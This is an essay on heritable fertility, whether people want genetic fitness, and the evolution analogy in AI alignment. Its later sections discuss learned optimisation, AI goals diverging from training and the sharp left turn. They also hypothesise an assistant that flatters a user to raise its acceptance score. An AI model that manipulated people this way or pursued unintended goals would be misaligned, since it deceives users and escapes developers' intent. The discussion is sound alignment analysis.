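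Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent random events. θ is then always f + 1, so the birth rate rises by h² every generation. They set h² at 0.3 and a generation at thirty years, so a country with a rate of 1.5 would return to 2.1 in about sixty years.

For 2095–2100, their model gives a world birth rate of 2.21, compared with 1.82 without heritability. Europe's rate would be 2.46 instead of 1.83. The world would have 12.4 billion people in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion.

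The Poisson assumption probably exaggerates the rise a little, because many families in rich countries have two children. If the average is 1.8 children and the standard deviation is 1.2, θ is only 0.8 above f, and the rate rises by 0.24 per generation instead of 0.3. The starting population projection matters more. The UN's projection for 2100 has dropped by about a billion since its 2015 edition, to 10.18 billion, so adding the same genetic effect to the current projection would give a smaller total.

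Even if the model's numbers are right, selection won't necessarily make people want children more. Collins and Page deliberately don't specify which traits are responsible. They mention the wish for children, but also personality, the ability to attract a mate and physical fertility. People who often forget to take their contraceptive pills may also leave more descendants than careful people. Because unintended pregnancies are still so common, selection for carelessness could be considerable.

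*Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* (Henneberg and Rühli, 2026) argues that weaker natural selection is already reducing the physical ability to have children. If so, people could come to want children more but find it harder to conceive them.

### Children who don't follow their parents

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, object that a group with large families won't necessarily take over. Their example has two types of women and counts only daughters, so an average of one daughter per woman is enough to replace each generation. Women of the high type have 1.2 daughters on average, and women of the low type have 0.33. Of the high type's daughters, 80 per cent become the high type and the rest become the low type. Of the low type's daughters, 75 per cent become the low type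 and 25 per cent become the high type.

The average high-type mother therefore has 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 daughters who are like her, which isn't quite enough to replace her. Some daughters of low-type mothers become high-type, but too few to make up the shortfall. In the long run about three quarters of women are of the high type, and each generation is still about 1.3 per cent smaller than the last. The outcome is sensitive to small changes. If 85 per cent of the high type's daughters took after their mothers instead of 80, each mother would have 1.02 such daughters and the population would grow.

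The example fits religion or a way of life better than it fits genes. A daughter who leaves her parents' church can stop passing on its customs, but she still carries her parents' genetic variants and can pass those on. Arenberg and colleagues acknowledge that fixed switching rates don't fit standard genetics, and offer other models in which the rates depend on how common each type is and the population still shrinks.

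Their evidence about actual groups gives more reason to doubt that one of them will keep the birth rate up. In 46 of 48 mostly developing countries, women born later had fewer children by age 30. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town, and found the same decline in every group. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but family size fell by about 20 per cent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019.

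Ideas can spread between unrelated people, and much faster than genes. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, model a population in which children inherit preferences from their parents but learn lifestyles from other people. As Collins and Page describe the model, a new lifestyle with few children spreads quickly because many people would have preferred it all along, and the birth rate drops. People who still want large families then make up a growing share of each generation, so the birth rate recovers. But if new lifestyles keep arriving fast enough, the birth rate can stay low indefinitely.

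Studies of real families give mixed evidence about how strong the recovery might be. Vogl (2015) examined 40 developing countries and found that daughters' family sizes came to resemble their mothers' more closely as birth rates fell, which raised the overall rate somewhat. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that the resemblance has weakened in France, where it was only half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s, after adjusting for social and economic background.

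Culture has also changed birth rates much faster than genetic selection so far. Singapore's birth rate fell by 0.37 children per woman in ten years, more than the 0.3 that Collins and Page's model adds in thirty. The model could still be right, since selection may be raising birth rates slightly while culture lowers them by more, but the fall makes a forecast for 2100 very uncertain. Geruso and Spears conclude that low birth rates are likely to last.

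In *Fertility is going to go up*, Collins answers that selection can work even if policy, incentives and women's opportunities drive the birth rate. People respond to these differently, and if the differences are partly genetic, the genes of those who still have large families will spread. This holds while conditions stay the same, but the people who kept having children after the pill arrived may not be the ones who keep having them after the next invention. Collins and Page themselves mention virtual reality so attractive that it changes how much people interact.

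## Whether anyone wants fitness itself

A woman who says she wants children may mean that she wants to bring up a child, or to have one who carries her genes. She may also want a great many descendants, or want her traits to live on. She is much less likely to want to maximise her inclusive genetic fitness. If she did, her children would matter to her only as one way of getting her genes into later generations, alongside her nieces, nephews and cousins.

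In ordinary family life these five wants lead to much the same behaviour, so only unusual choices can separate them.

| Want | Behaviour that would show it |
|---|---|
| To raise children | Adopting a child when that is surer or quicker than fertility treatment |
| To have genetic children | Accepting a worse chance of having a child in order to use one's own eggs or sperm |
| To have many descendants | Donating eggs or sperm as often as possible, whoever raises the children |
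| To see one's traits continue | Choosing partners, donors or embryos for their likeness to oneself |
| To maximise inclusive genetic fitness | Giving up one's own children whenever relatives' reproduction would gain enough |

### Why people want genetic children

Almost everyone who starts fertility treatment would rather have a child who is genetically theirs. For *The importance of genetic parenthood for infertile men and women* (2017), Hendriks, Peeraer and colleagues sent questionnaires to both partners of 201 couples who had just had their first appointment at one of two Belgian clinics. Of the 195 people who replied, 98 per cent preferred genetic parenthood. Among the men, 42 per cent wanted only a child who was genetically their own, compared with 30 per cent of the women.

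People who go to a fertility clinic are likely to care more than most about a genetic link to their children. In *Fertility preservation decision making amongst Australian transgender and non-binary adults*, only a third of the 244 people who answered the question thought such a link was important, compared with 71 per cent of those who had taken steps to preserve their fertility.

The reasons people in Belgium gave for wanting genetic parenthood have little to do with fitness. Hendriks and colleagues asked them to rate 30 motives and grouped these into 11 categories. The most important category was "to experience a natural process", which includes conceiving through sex and having a child who represents the couple's union. Two categories ranked next: avoiding legal doubts or interference from a donor, and protecting the relationship. The category that includes carrying on one's genes and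 bloodline was in the group below those, tied with five others.

Both men and women also cared more about their partner being the child's genetic parent than about being the genetic parent themselves. Someone who wanted fitness would have the opposite preference, because a woman's child carries the same share of her genes whoever the father is. A husband might put more effort into raising a child he had fathered, so the preference could still help spread her genes indirectly. But a simpler explanation is that people want a child who belongs to both partners.

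*Single fathers' experiences of using egg donation and surrogacy* describes a similar case. One father felt more comfortable using an egg donor who was not the surrogate, because then the surrogate was "just growing my baby rather than giving me yours". He would have supplied half of the child's genes either way, so his worry was about who would count as the parent.

### Own eggs, donated eggs and adoption

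What people give up to have a genetic child is better evidence of how much they want one than how they rate its importance. *‘Genes versus children’* (Kirkman-Brown and Martins, 2020) cites an estimate that a 40-year-old European woman with no previous children has a 23 per cent chance of having a baby with her own eggs and a 55 per cent chance with donated ones. If she can try only one route and chooses her own eggs, she must value a genetic child at least about 2.4 times (55/23) as much as a child from a donor's egg.

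Many patients choose their own eggs and sperm, even against medical advice, and some couples have lied about their age to be allowed to. Their wish for genetic children may be weaker than this suggests. Kirkman-Brown and Martins add that patients tend to overestimate their chances of success, and that clinics often leave donation until several treatments have failed. A woman who believes her own eggs give her a 50 per cent chance of success thinks she gives up little by using them.

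*The relative importance of genetic parenthood* (2019) avoided this problem by telling people the odds. It asked 173 patients with severe infertility to choose between imaginary treatments that differed in safety, cost, success rate and whether the child would be genetically theirs. The patients would give up genetic parenthood for an 18 per cent increase in the pregnancy rate, a saving of €3,500 or a 3.6 per cent reduction in the risk to the child's health. The choices were hypothetical, the group was small, and people who have already struggled to conceive may have lowered their hopes. Even so, their willingness to forgo a genetic child to save €3,500 is striking, given that nearly everyone in the Belgian survey preferred a genetic child.

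Someone who wanted only fitness would refuse such an offer, since a stranger's egg adds nothing to her fitness however likely it is to produce a baby. Her sister's eggs would add something, because a child has a relatedness of one half to its genetic mother and one quarter to the mother's full sister. If a younger sister's eggs work as well as other donated eggs, they give the 40-year-old an expected relatedness of 0.55 × 1/4 = 0.14, compared with 0.23 × 1/2 = 0.12 from her own. She would therefore maximise her inclusive fitness by asking her sister before trying her own eggs. Clinics usually treat donated eggs as a last resort, and there is no sign of patients demanding a sister's eggs first.

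Adoption completely separates raising a child from having a genetic one. Kirkman-Brown and Martins remark that adoption, where possible, could count as 100 per cent successful in providing a child to raise. But *Hereditary diseases and child wish* describes couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease, and only a few of them considered adoption, fostering or donors. Even most of those who chose one of these would have preferred a child related to both partners. People clearly want genetic children as well as children to raise, and for many of them the wish to raise a child is stronger.

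### Sperm banks as a test

Dynomight thinks donating sperm is by far the best way for a man today to have many descendants. It takes a few hours, and someone else pays to raise the child. Yet most men never consider it. *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), points out that sperm banks have to pay their donors. If men badly wanted descendants, they would pay the banks to take their sperm.

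One of Soares's readers looked into sperm donation and found the case less clear-cut. Sperm banks accept only 1 to 10 per cent of applicants, customers pass over many of those accepted, and donors have to abstain from sex before each visit. Many countries also limit how many children a donor can have. The Dutch guideline is 25, according to CBS News' *Sperm donor father of at least 550 kids banned from donating*, which is still about fourteen times the average for Swedish men. If every accepted donor reached that limit, an applicant with a 10 per cent chance of acceptance could expect 2.5 children, and one with a 1 per cent chance 0.25. Few accepted donors reach the limit, so the real figures are lower, but a man who wanted descendants would at least apply.

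Regulation can't explain the lack of interest either. Before doctors could freeze sperm, there were no limits, and one man could donate to hundreds of women, according to a fertility specialist interviewed in Ynetnews' *The Dutchman with 550 kids, Telegram’s founder with 100*. Doctors had to find donors among students and soldiers. That period is an imperfect test because donation was secretive and many men may not have known about it. But today's limits are easy to evade. *Regulering in Nederland van massadonatie in internationale context*, an article in a Dutch law journal, cites a 2025 news report that a popular fertility clinic had knowingly created mass donors for years.

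The newness of sperm banks is a good explanation of why men have no instinct to visit them, but it doesn't explain why a man who already wanted many descendants, and could read about them, would ignore them. People are quick to use new inventions that get them what they want. The contraceptive pill is about as new as commercial sperm banking, and vastly more people have used it.

Dynomight also considers the objection that gamete donation is an edge case, since birth rates are falling mainly because people don't care enough about being parents. That may be right about birth rates, but donation is still a useful test of what people want, because it provides descendants without parenthood. Many men dislike the idea of having children they will never know, which suggests that they want children to raise. Some may also want many descendants, but not enough to overcome this dislike, so the test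 shows only that most men don't want this strongly, not that they don't want it at all. The test is less informative about women, because donating eggs involves hormone injections and a surgical procedure.

### Men with hundreds of children

The best-documented exception is Jonathan Meijer, a Dutchman who had at least 550 children before a court in The Hague banned him from donating sperm in April 2023. *Dagvaarding in kort geding* (2023) is the summons in that case, filed by Stichting Donorkind, a foundation that represents donor-conceived children. It is one side's account, but it quotes him at length. He donated at eleven Dutch clinics and admitted telling them, when asked, that he wasn't donating elsewhere. He also found parents online and told them he had only a few donor children. He claimed to keep track of every birth, and his own count rose from 250 in February 2021 to 550 two years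 later.

The true number is uncertain. The foundation calculated that one Danish sperm bank alone could account for about 450 children, based on 200 donations, 15 straws of sperm per donation and a 15 per cent success rate. This assumes women used every straw. Meijer put the figure at 40 or 50. Stichting Donorkind later mentioned estimates of 3,000 children worldwide in a summons.

In a newspaper interview quoted in the first summons, Meijer agreed that the urge to reproduce was part of his motivation. He thought all donors liked the idea of having more offspring. According to the Dutch Ministry of Health's notes on the hearing (2023), an attempt to settle failed because he wanted to keep donating occasionally. Meijer comes about as close to wanting many descendants as anyone in the evidence.

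But Meijer wanted other things too. He said that he enjoyed helping people and liked the idea of the children and parents getting to know one another as one big family. In NL Times' *Sperm donor who fathered 550 children calls actions a “whole new concept”*, he describes a private network in which his children can contact him. DutchNews' *Mass sperm donor ordered to remove videos or face €100,000 fine* (2025) reports that a judge ordered him that year to take down videos addressed to the children, after parents complained that he was trying to influence their lives. Meijer also said he would consider stopping if he found a partner. A man who wanted only descendants would have little reason to make such videos, and even less to consider stopping for a partner.

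The summons also cites a report that mass donors compete to have the most children. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some men who spread their genes as widely as possible mainly enjoy winning, and would compete just as hard over some other kind of children if those counted instead.

Other donors show that the number of children a man has is weak evidence of what he wanted. A Dutch donor known as Simon admitted in August 2026 to having at least 199 children. In a letter quoted in Origo's *Átverte a szülőket* (2026), he wrote that his only motives were recognition and the parents' happiness, and that the total was higher than he had hoped or wanted. He was apologising to families he had lied to, so he had reason to play down any wish for a high number. SDNA's *Σοκ από διεθνή έρευνα* describes another man, who began donating in 2005 as a paid student and may have done it only because he needed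 the money. A sperm bank sold his sperm for about 17 years, and he has at least 197 children. The two men have almost the same number of known children, although Simon spent years seeking out parents under false names and the other man may have had no idea how many children he had.

Rich men face fewer obstacles to having many children. If each birth through a surrogate costs $150,000, a man with a billion dollars could have more than 6,000 children. Ynetnews reports that the founder of the messaging service Telegram has a hundred children through sperm donation, but most rich men have families of ordinary size. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children either. Moulay Ismail of Morocco, who reportedly had 1,171, was unusual even among men who could have done the same.

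### Soares's thought experiments

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares asks readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a mechanism that does more for their fitness. The mechanism would do whatever that enjoyment once did, such as leading people to settle in safe places with plenty of food, but do it better. The offer also makes up exactly for any attractiveness to partners that they would lose by no longer enjoying art. Soares would refuse, and he expects most people to refuse without calculating how many children they would gain or lose.

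Soares's harsher offer is to kill the reader and use the same atoms to build something that only promotes the reader's genes. Someone who wanted only fitness would eagerly accept. Soares finds the offer abhorrent, and not just because he would die. He says he would gladly accept if the replacement pursued his own considered values instead.

Refusing either offer shows that a person wants something besides fitness, but they might want fitness too. Someone who cared deeply about both their genes and sunsets might also refuse. Soares's question about children is more revealing because it removes the genes but keeps the children. He asks whether parents would feel that almost everything of value had been lost if their children gave up their genomes and moved to silicon.

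One reader objected that hypothetical questions can't reveal what people want. Someone who wanted only descendants would deny it, perhaps even to themselves, because admitting it would put off friends and partners. This is a reasonable worry about any survey, but it is less convincing about sperm donation. Donation was anonymous in most places for decades, so a man who secretly wanted descendants could have had dozens without telling anyone.

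### People who plan for descendants

Several of Soares's readers thought he was wrong about themselves or people they knew. One knew people, mostly women, who based every major decision on the number and quality of their offspring. They might wait for a better partner even though this left them fewer years to have children. The reader accepted that such people are now a small minority.

Planning of this kind is evidence that parents strongly want their children to do well. Another commenter suggested testing whether they want fitness by asking if they would make their children poorer or less happy to have more grandchildren. There is some evidence of such a trade-off in Sweden, where people with smaller families had better-off descendants but fewer of them. The reader who had defended the planners replied that parents may overestimate how much quality helps, in which case they could want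 fitness and be bad at maximising it. That is possible, and researchers could check by showing such parents the Swedish results and seeing whether they decide to have more children. Some might, but parents who kept to two children and went on paying for music lessons would show that they cared about how the children's lives went.

Another reader, a father, said he would consider giving up his enjoyment of sights in return for ten more children, but only with his present wife, without pain for her, and with enough money to give each child a good start. He may well have been sincere, and few people would go as far. But his conditions describe a large, happy family more than a large number of genes, since ten children with ten other women would increase his fitness just as much.

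### Children without DNA

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a medical treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. It makes the person immune to every illness and lengthens their healthy life, without changing their personality or doing any harm. They expect that many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it, and that almost everyone would be once it was cheap and proven. They conclude that people like having children and families, but don't care about propagating their DNA.

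The prediction seems right, although nobody can test it yet. The closest real choice is embryo testing, which couples with a family history of hereditary disease use mainly because they want a healthy child. To avoid one harmful variant, they reject some embryos that carry their genes. But the child they have is still genetically theirs, so their choice is weak evidence of whether parents would accept a child with no DNA at all.

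*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay critical of comparisons between evolution and AI training, objects that the case treats selection as acting on molecules, when it acts on units of heredity that affect traits. If selection favoured molecules, animals should carry many spare copies of their genome in every cell, which would take few resources. They don't, and human red blood cells even discard their DNA. On this view, spreading one's genes means having children who inherit one's traits, whatever the traits are stored in. The essay adds that most people want many people like themselves to exist in the future, and so want their genes to spread.

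The biological point is correct, and it weakens the medical case. If treated people's children inherit their parents' traits through the new machinery as reliably as through DNA, the treatment changes only how those traits are stored, and a parent who accepts it gives up nothing that selection acts on. The case would be a better test if the treatment also broke the inheritance. The treated children would be the same people as before, but their own children would get a standard set of traits unrelated to the family's. More parents would probably hesitate. In *Views of male childhood cancer survivors on fertility preservation and restoration*, four of five men interviewed wanted a biological child, partly so that they could recognise themselves and their family in the child. If parents still accepted the treatment for the sake of their children's health, they would be putting that health ahead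 of passing on their traits.

But wanting one's traits to continue is further from wanting fitness than the essay suggests. Selection depends on differences between people, and nearly everyone has two hands, a sense of humour and a capacity for language. If people want the future to contain those traits, other people's children satisfy that wish as well as their own do. They would be wishing for fitness only if they wanted their own distinctive traits to become more common than other people's.

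People also choose which of their traits they want to pass on. The reader who had defended the planners considered herself close to a fitness maximiser and identified strongly with her bloodline, but she was happy to leave out her poor eyesight. A disease that begins at 60 is a clearer example. Parents who want to spare their child the disease have an excellent reason to pay for a test that removes it, but someone who wanted only fitness would have no reason to, because the disease hardly affects how many children a person has.

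People who want to pass something on also may not want as many descendants as possible. A man who wants his mother's laugh to survive may be entirely satisfied when his daughter has it, though his fitness would be higher if twenty children had it. Some of what people hope to pass on isn't genetic. The cancer survivors wanted to continue the family name, for example, and an adopted child can do that.

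### Why the want might be hard to evolve

The simplest explanation of why people don't want inclusive fitness is that nobody had the idea until Hamilton's time. In his comment on Soares's post, Pope argues that because our ancestors never thought about inclusive fitness, selection had no chance to favour people who found the idea appealing. Hoping that people would come to want it anyway, he says, is like shaping a plane's body before take-off and expecting it to land at a particular airport its designers had never heard of.

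*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that genes build a brain but don't determine its thoughts, and that they can't specify an adult who will reliably want something as abstract as fitness, whatever surroundings that adult grows up in. This may be too strong, since many people acquire a lasting desire for status, which is also abstract. But people get frequent feedback about their status from others, whereas nobody can observe their own inclusive fitness, because most of the results come after they die.

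Grandchildren are a problem for the explanation that people lacked the concept. Our ancestors knew what a grandchild was, and many lived to see some. The number of surviving grandchildren is also a much better measure of fitness than the number of sexual partners or status in the tribe. If having the concept were enough, selection should have produced people who wanted as many grandchildren as possible. In an online discussion of this argument, one participant said he felt better picturing two grandchildren than none, but a hundred seemed worse than two, partly because he valued peace and quiet. He said that on an ordinary day, wanting to read books affected what he did far more than any thought of grandchildren. He believed that a version of himself who wanted only grandchildren would have more of them, especially today.

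Few people would disagree with him about the hundred grandchildren. But the number is so large that selection had little opportunity to shape feelings about it. In a population of stable size, people have on average two children who live to become parents, and four such grandchildren. Reaching a hundred would take, for example, ten surviving children who each had ten surviving children. A fairer comparison is between four grandchildren and eight, a difference that must have been common. Plenty of grandparents would be pleased to have eight, but hardly anyone arranges their life around having eight instead of four, even though grandchildren require far less from their grandparents than children do from their parents.

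Several obstacles could explain this without assuming a missing concept. Wanting grandchildren is useful only to someone who can work out which choices today will lead to them thirty years later. Samuelson and Swinkels's model implies that a creature that misjudges this does better with tastes for more immediate things. Selection also has to modify brains that already exist, and there may be no small genetic change that makes a person care more about grandchildren without affecting much else. In a reply to a comment on *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, its author suggests that an even stronger wish for descendants might have had drawbacks, if people who thought of little else neglected their friends or their surroundings.

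The delay seems the most important of these. A hungry child cries now, and a parent who feeds her gets a smile within minutes. By the time people can count their grandchildren, they have usually finished having children, so it is too late to learn from the result.

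## What this means for giving an AI human values

Alignment researchers use human evolution for two purposes that are easy to confuse. Some use it to identify human values, so that developers can give those values to an AI. Others use it to predict what an AI will want after training. Evolution could be a good guide to human values even if it is a poor model of machine learning, or the reverse.

### Evolutionary psychology as a definition of human values

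Value learning means building an AI that works out what people value and acts on it, so that nobody has to list those values in advance. Such an AI still needs a definition of what counts as a human value. The best-known candidate is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Nobody knows how to do that extrapolation, or whether it would lead to a single answer.

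Roger Dearnaley, who writes about alignment, proposes using evolutionary psychology instead. He defines human values as people's evolved preferences among outcomes. Some serve the fitness of a person and their relatives, such as wanting all the money in the bank. Others are compromises that let people live in groups, such as accepting that the money belongs to someone else. The AI would start from what evolutionary psychologists already know and do much of the remaining research itself.

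Dearnaley wants an AI to study what people want and use evolutionary theory to explain it, not to maximise anyone's fitness. But he admits that much of evolutionary psychology is still plausible guesswork. It is also unclear how often an AI would need the explanation. For example, researchers disagree about whether music evolved for courtship, bonding or signalling, or is only a by-product, but an AI could find out that people love music without settling the question.

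The theory would be more useful if an AI could use it to tell when people's wants are mistaken. Dearnaley expects an AI to ask whether it should let people eat as much sugar as they like, serve the wants they would have if they had evolved for modern conditions, or invent a better weight-loss drug. He concedes that evolutionary psychology doesn't really answer this, and falls back on something like Yudkowsky's extrapolation. That is a large concession, because such conflicts are much of what makes human values hard to specify.

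He is less cautious about how people should treat AI. He thinks moral concern evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures, whose interests we can't redesign, so people who extend it to an AI are making a "maladaptive" mistake. He adds that with a very capable AI, this mistake could lead to human extinction. One reader replied that a sentient being's suffering always matters, and that they wouldn't want to give up that conviction even if evolutionary theory called it an error. The reader also suggested storing such AIs, inactive, until people had the means to treat them well.

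Dearnaley's warning about extinction is a serious reason for caution, whatever one thinks of evolution. But calling a moral feeling maladaptive gives nobody a reason to abandon it. Contraception is maladaptive too, and couples who don't want children have no reason to stop using it.

### Value discordance

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) call this kind of conflict "value discordance". They discuss human enhancements, such as drugs that improve memory, and suggest that anyone who proposes one should ask why people haven't already evolved that way. Conditions may have changed, or evolution may have had no means of producing the trait, as with a titanium skeleton. The reason may also be value discordance, meaning that the trait would have lowered fitness but is good by people's own standards. People might be able to add such a trait even though they couldn't design a human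 body, just as a mediocre mechanic who could never design a BMW could turn one into a rain collector if he wanted rainwater.

Happiness is one example of how what people want can differ from what increases reproductive fitness. People quickly get used to good things and want more. Jealousy, anxiety and envy of other people's status may have helped their ancestors reproduce while making them miserable. A treatment that eased these feelings might have reduced an ancestor's fitness, but people today could still reasonably want it.

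Bostrom and Sandberg also imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. In the ancestral environment, a very compassionate man might have been bad at threatening revenge, spared enemies who later came back, or helped people who could never help him. Many people would hope the drug had these effects, which also explain why evolution didn't make everyone more compassionate.

They accept that fitness and human values overlap a good deal. Their examples are health, good eyesight and musicality, which they say helped to attract mates. Musicality is a shakier example than they suggest, because there is little evidence that music evolved for courtship.

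For value learning, the most useful part of their argument is a warning about side effects. Suppose an AI discovers a drug that greatly improves mathematical ability. Before recommending it, the AI should ask what disadvantage the drug would have had for an ancestor. If the disadvantage is that the brain would have needed more food, most people in rich countries can easily eat more. If the AI can't think of any disadvantage, it should suspect that it has missed something, possibly a serious medical side effect. The AI could use facts about fitness this way to avoid harming people, without using them to decide what people ought to want.

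### Copying evolution's method

Geoffrey Miller, whose theories of courtship came up earlier, wants alignment researchers to borrow evolution's method. He compares people's future relationship with superintelligent AI to the relationship between genes and the brains they build. Genes are slow and can't perceive anything, yet they build brains that mostly help them spread.

He illustrates this with a 1991 simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman, in which creatures lived in a virtual world of food, obstacles and predators. Each creature had one neural network that chose its actions and another that rated situations as good or bad. The creature learned to seek whatever the second network rated highly. The virtual world gave out no rewards, so what a creature learned to seek depended on the ratings it inherited. The early creatures inherited terrible ratings, and learning could make them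 better at running towards predators. Selection took many generations to produce ratings that made learning useful.

Miller points out that animals have many separate motives, such as hunger, fear and preferences about mates, and he doubts that a single master goal would work for an AI either. He suggests dividing alignment into smaller problems. Teaching a household robot to look after children may need a different solution from teaching an AI to share electricity fairly. He also warns that evolution got its results through quadrillions of failures, and that people can't risk that many.

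One reader objected that evolution solves every problem by trial and error, so the number of failures doesn't show how hard the problem would be for an engineer. That seems right. The reader also pointed out that a person has to choose between television and the gym, so something in the brain must weigh the separate motives.

Even if developers copied evolution's method perfectly, they would still have to decide which motives to install. Ackley and Littman's creatures ended up with useful ratings because the simulation removed those that failed to survive and reproduce. Developers who bred AIs this way would have to decide what counts as failure.

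### Two ways of guessing what someone wants

Suppose Elena is 35 and has a young daughter. She sings in a choir two evenings a week, smokes, and has used contraception for five years. Two AI assistants try to improve her life. One infers what she wants from what would raise her reproductive fitness, and the other from her choices and the reasons she gives.

Before it knows anything about Elena, the assistant that relies on fitness correctly guesses that she wants enough to eat, friends she can trust and her daughter to be safe. It urges her to stop smoking, which she would like to do. But then it tells her to leave the choir, stop using contraception and donate eggs to every clinic that will take them. It doesn't change its advice when she complains, because her complaints have no bearing on how many descendants she could have.

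The assistant that relies on choices soon learns how much the choir matters to Elena. But she also buys cigarettes every day, and if it looked only at her purchases, it would order them in bulk. It doesn't, because she says she has tried to quit four times. Her statements can mislead it too, for example if she claims to enjoy difficult novels because she would like to be someone who does.

Her past choices also reveal little about situations she has never faced. If a new medicine would take away her sense of smell, her shopping history doesn't show whether she would mind. An assistant that knew how smell protected her ancestors from rotten food would at least think to ask her about losing it.

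A starting guess based on fitness does little harm if the assistant lets other evidence correct it. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that Elena wants a second child, which means odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that women who want another child use contraception in any given year with probability 0.3, while women who don't want one use it with probability 0.95. After five years of contraception, the odds are

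9 × (0.3/0.95)⁵ ≈ 0.03

The probability that Elena wants another child has fallen below 3 per cent, but this calculation treats every year as a separate decision. If her flat has been too small for another child all along, five years of contraception may be little stronger evidence than one. The odds are then 9 × (0.3/0.95), or about 2.8 to 1, a probability of 74 per cent. The assistant can't tell from her use of contraception which explanation is right, so it has to ask her.

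A more serious weakness of relying on people's choices is that an AI can change them. If developers score the assistant by how often Elena accepts its suggestions, it could raise its score by flattering her until she accepts almost anything. The assistant scored on her fitness has no reason to try this, because flattery wouldn't raise her fitness. Still, a better remedy than switching to fitness is to ask people what they want when they are calm and well informed, and to check later whether they are glad they got it.

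### The argument from evolution to AI

When researchers use evolution to predict what AI systems will want, their argument usually depends on fitness being a poor guide to human values. They argue that people were selected for fitness but ended up wanting other things.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the argument its standard technical form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. In outline, it runs as follows:

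1. Training searches through possible neural networks and keeps changes that improve the score.
2. On difficult tasks, it may find a network that itself searches for ways to reach some goal.
3. Training selects the network for its performance, so any goal that leads to good performance during training can survive.
4. A goal that merely goes along with a high score may be easier to find, or quicker to act on, than the goal the developers intended.
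5. When conditions change, the network may skilfully pursue the wrong goal.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses human evolution to illustrate how training could go wrong. Natural selection is the outer search, and it produced the human brain, which searches for ways to achieve its own goals. The paper presents this kind of failure as a possibility and discusses what would make it more or less likely.

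Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) rely on evolution more heavily in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their conclusion is much stronger:

1. Natural selection favoured genes that spread.
2. It produced people with tastes, such as a taste for sweetness, that used to help their genes spread.
3. Intelligence and technology gave people new ways to satisfy those tastes, such as artificial sweeteners, which do nothing for their genes.
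4. The process that trains an AI likewise keeps whatever raises the score, and nobody chooses the wants it leaves behind.
5. A far more capable AI will have many new options, and what it most prefers will almost certainly not be what its developers intended.

The critical essay *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"* takes the book's core idea to be that the smarter something gets, the more options it has that early attempts at control didn't cover.

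*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* gives a shorter version of the argument, based on the fact that humans are the only case we have of a process creating general intelligence. A single case can prove that something is possible, but it is very little evidence of how often it happens.

### Whether training resembles evolution

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that evolution is a misleading example as well as a single one. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a moment when an AI's abilities suddenly improve in many areas at once but its good behaviour doesn't carry over.

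Pope's main objection is that evolution never shaped human thinking directly. It changed the genome, which sets up a brain with learning rules and reward circuits, and that brain then learns over a lifetime. Training an AI, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that does the thinking. In an earlier post, *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Pope also argues that a genome has very few adjustable parts compared with a brain or a modern neural network, and that the number of parts strongly affects how a system learns. He therefore thinks learning within a human lifetime is a closer comparison than evolution, though he considers that a low standard.

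*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* sets out a similar comparison with a program that learns to play Pac-Man:

| In humans | In the Pac-Man program |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code that engineers wrote for training and running it |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | How the trained program plays |

Evolution has no row in this table because the engineers who write the code have taken its place.

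Pope also counts ancient and modern people as separate training runs, because everybody learns throughout life. He denies that people were trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern one. A woman today who loves ice cream learned to want it by eating it as a child and enjoying it. The comparison in AI would be two copies of a system trained on different data, and it wouldn't be surprising if those behaved differently.

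Pope explains the sudden growth of human abilities in the same way. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while evolution adjusts the genome once. For most of history, nearly everything people learned died with them. Once culture preserved even one part in 10,000 of it, knowledge grew roughly 100,000 times as fast as evolution could add to it. Pope sees no similar untapped source of growth in AI, because developers already use most of their computing power to train the model itself. He compares drawing lessons from evolution to studying cars that explode because their maker used land mines as hubcaps, a cause that doesn't apply to other companies' cars.

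Defenders of the analogy have several replies. One critic objected that Pope's standard would rule out almost any argument from past cases, since two cases always differ in some mechanism. That objection is fair if the difference in mechanism doesn't affect the conclusion, but Pope claims it does. Another asked whether AI models that reason at great length about hard problems already come close to the arrangement Pope thought no sane developer would build, where most of the learning happens out of the developers' reach. The resemblance is only partial, because developers can also train the reasoning based on its results.

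A stronger reply is that lifetime learning leaves a similar gap between what a learner is rewarded for and what it wants. Suppose a child's brain has a reward circuit that responds to sugar. She learns to love the sweets she is given, whether lollipops or chocolate, but she doesn't learn to want the circuit to be active. As an adult, she would probably refuse an electrode that kept it active all day. One participant in a discussion of Pope's ideas found it odd to call this a failure, since selection kept the brain's rewards for their effects on behaviour and nothing required her to maximise them. But whether or not it counts as a failure, the example supports the prediction that a learner can end up wanting something other than its reward.

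Lifetime learning makes the prediction less gloomy. If what a learner wants depends on what it experiences, developers have far more influence than evolution had, because they choose the training data. They can also give feedback quickly. Someone in another discussion argued that people reliably want food, sex and love because they get frequent feedback about them, and concluded that evolution suggests alignment should be easy. A sceptic took the same evidence to show that evolution succeeded only with targets that were easy to instil, and had millions or billions of attempts. Both could be right if honesty is an easy target, but nobody yet knows how easy it is.

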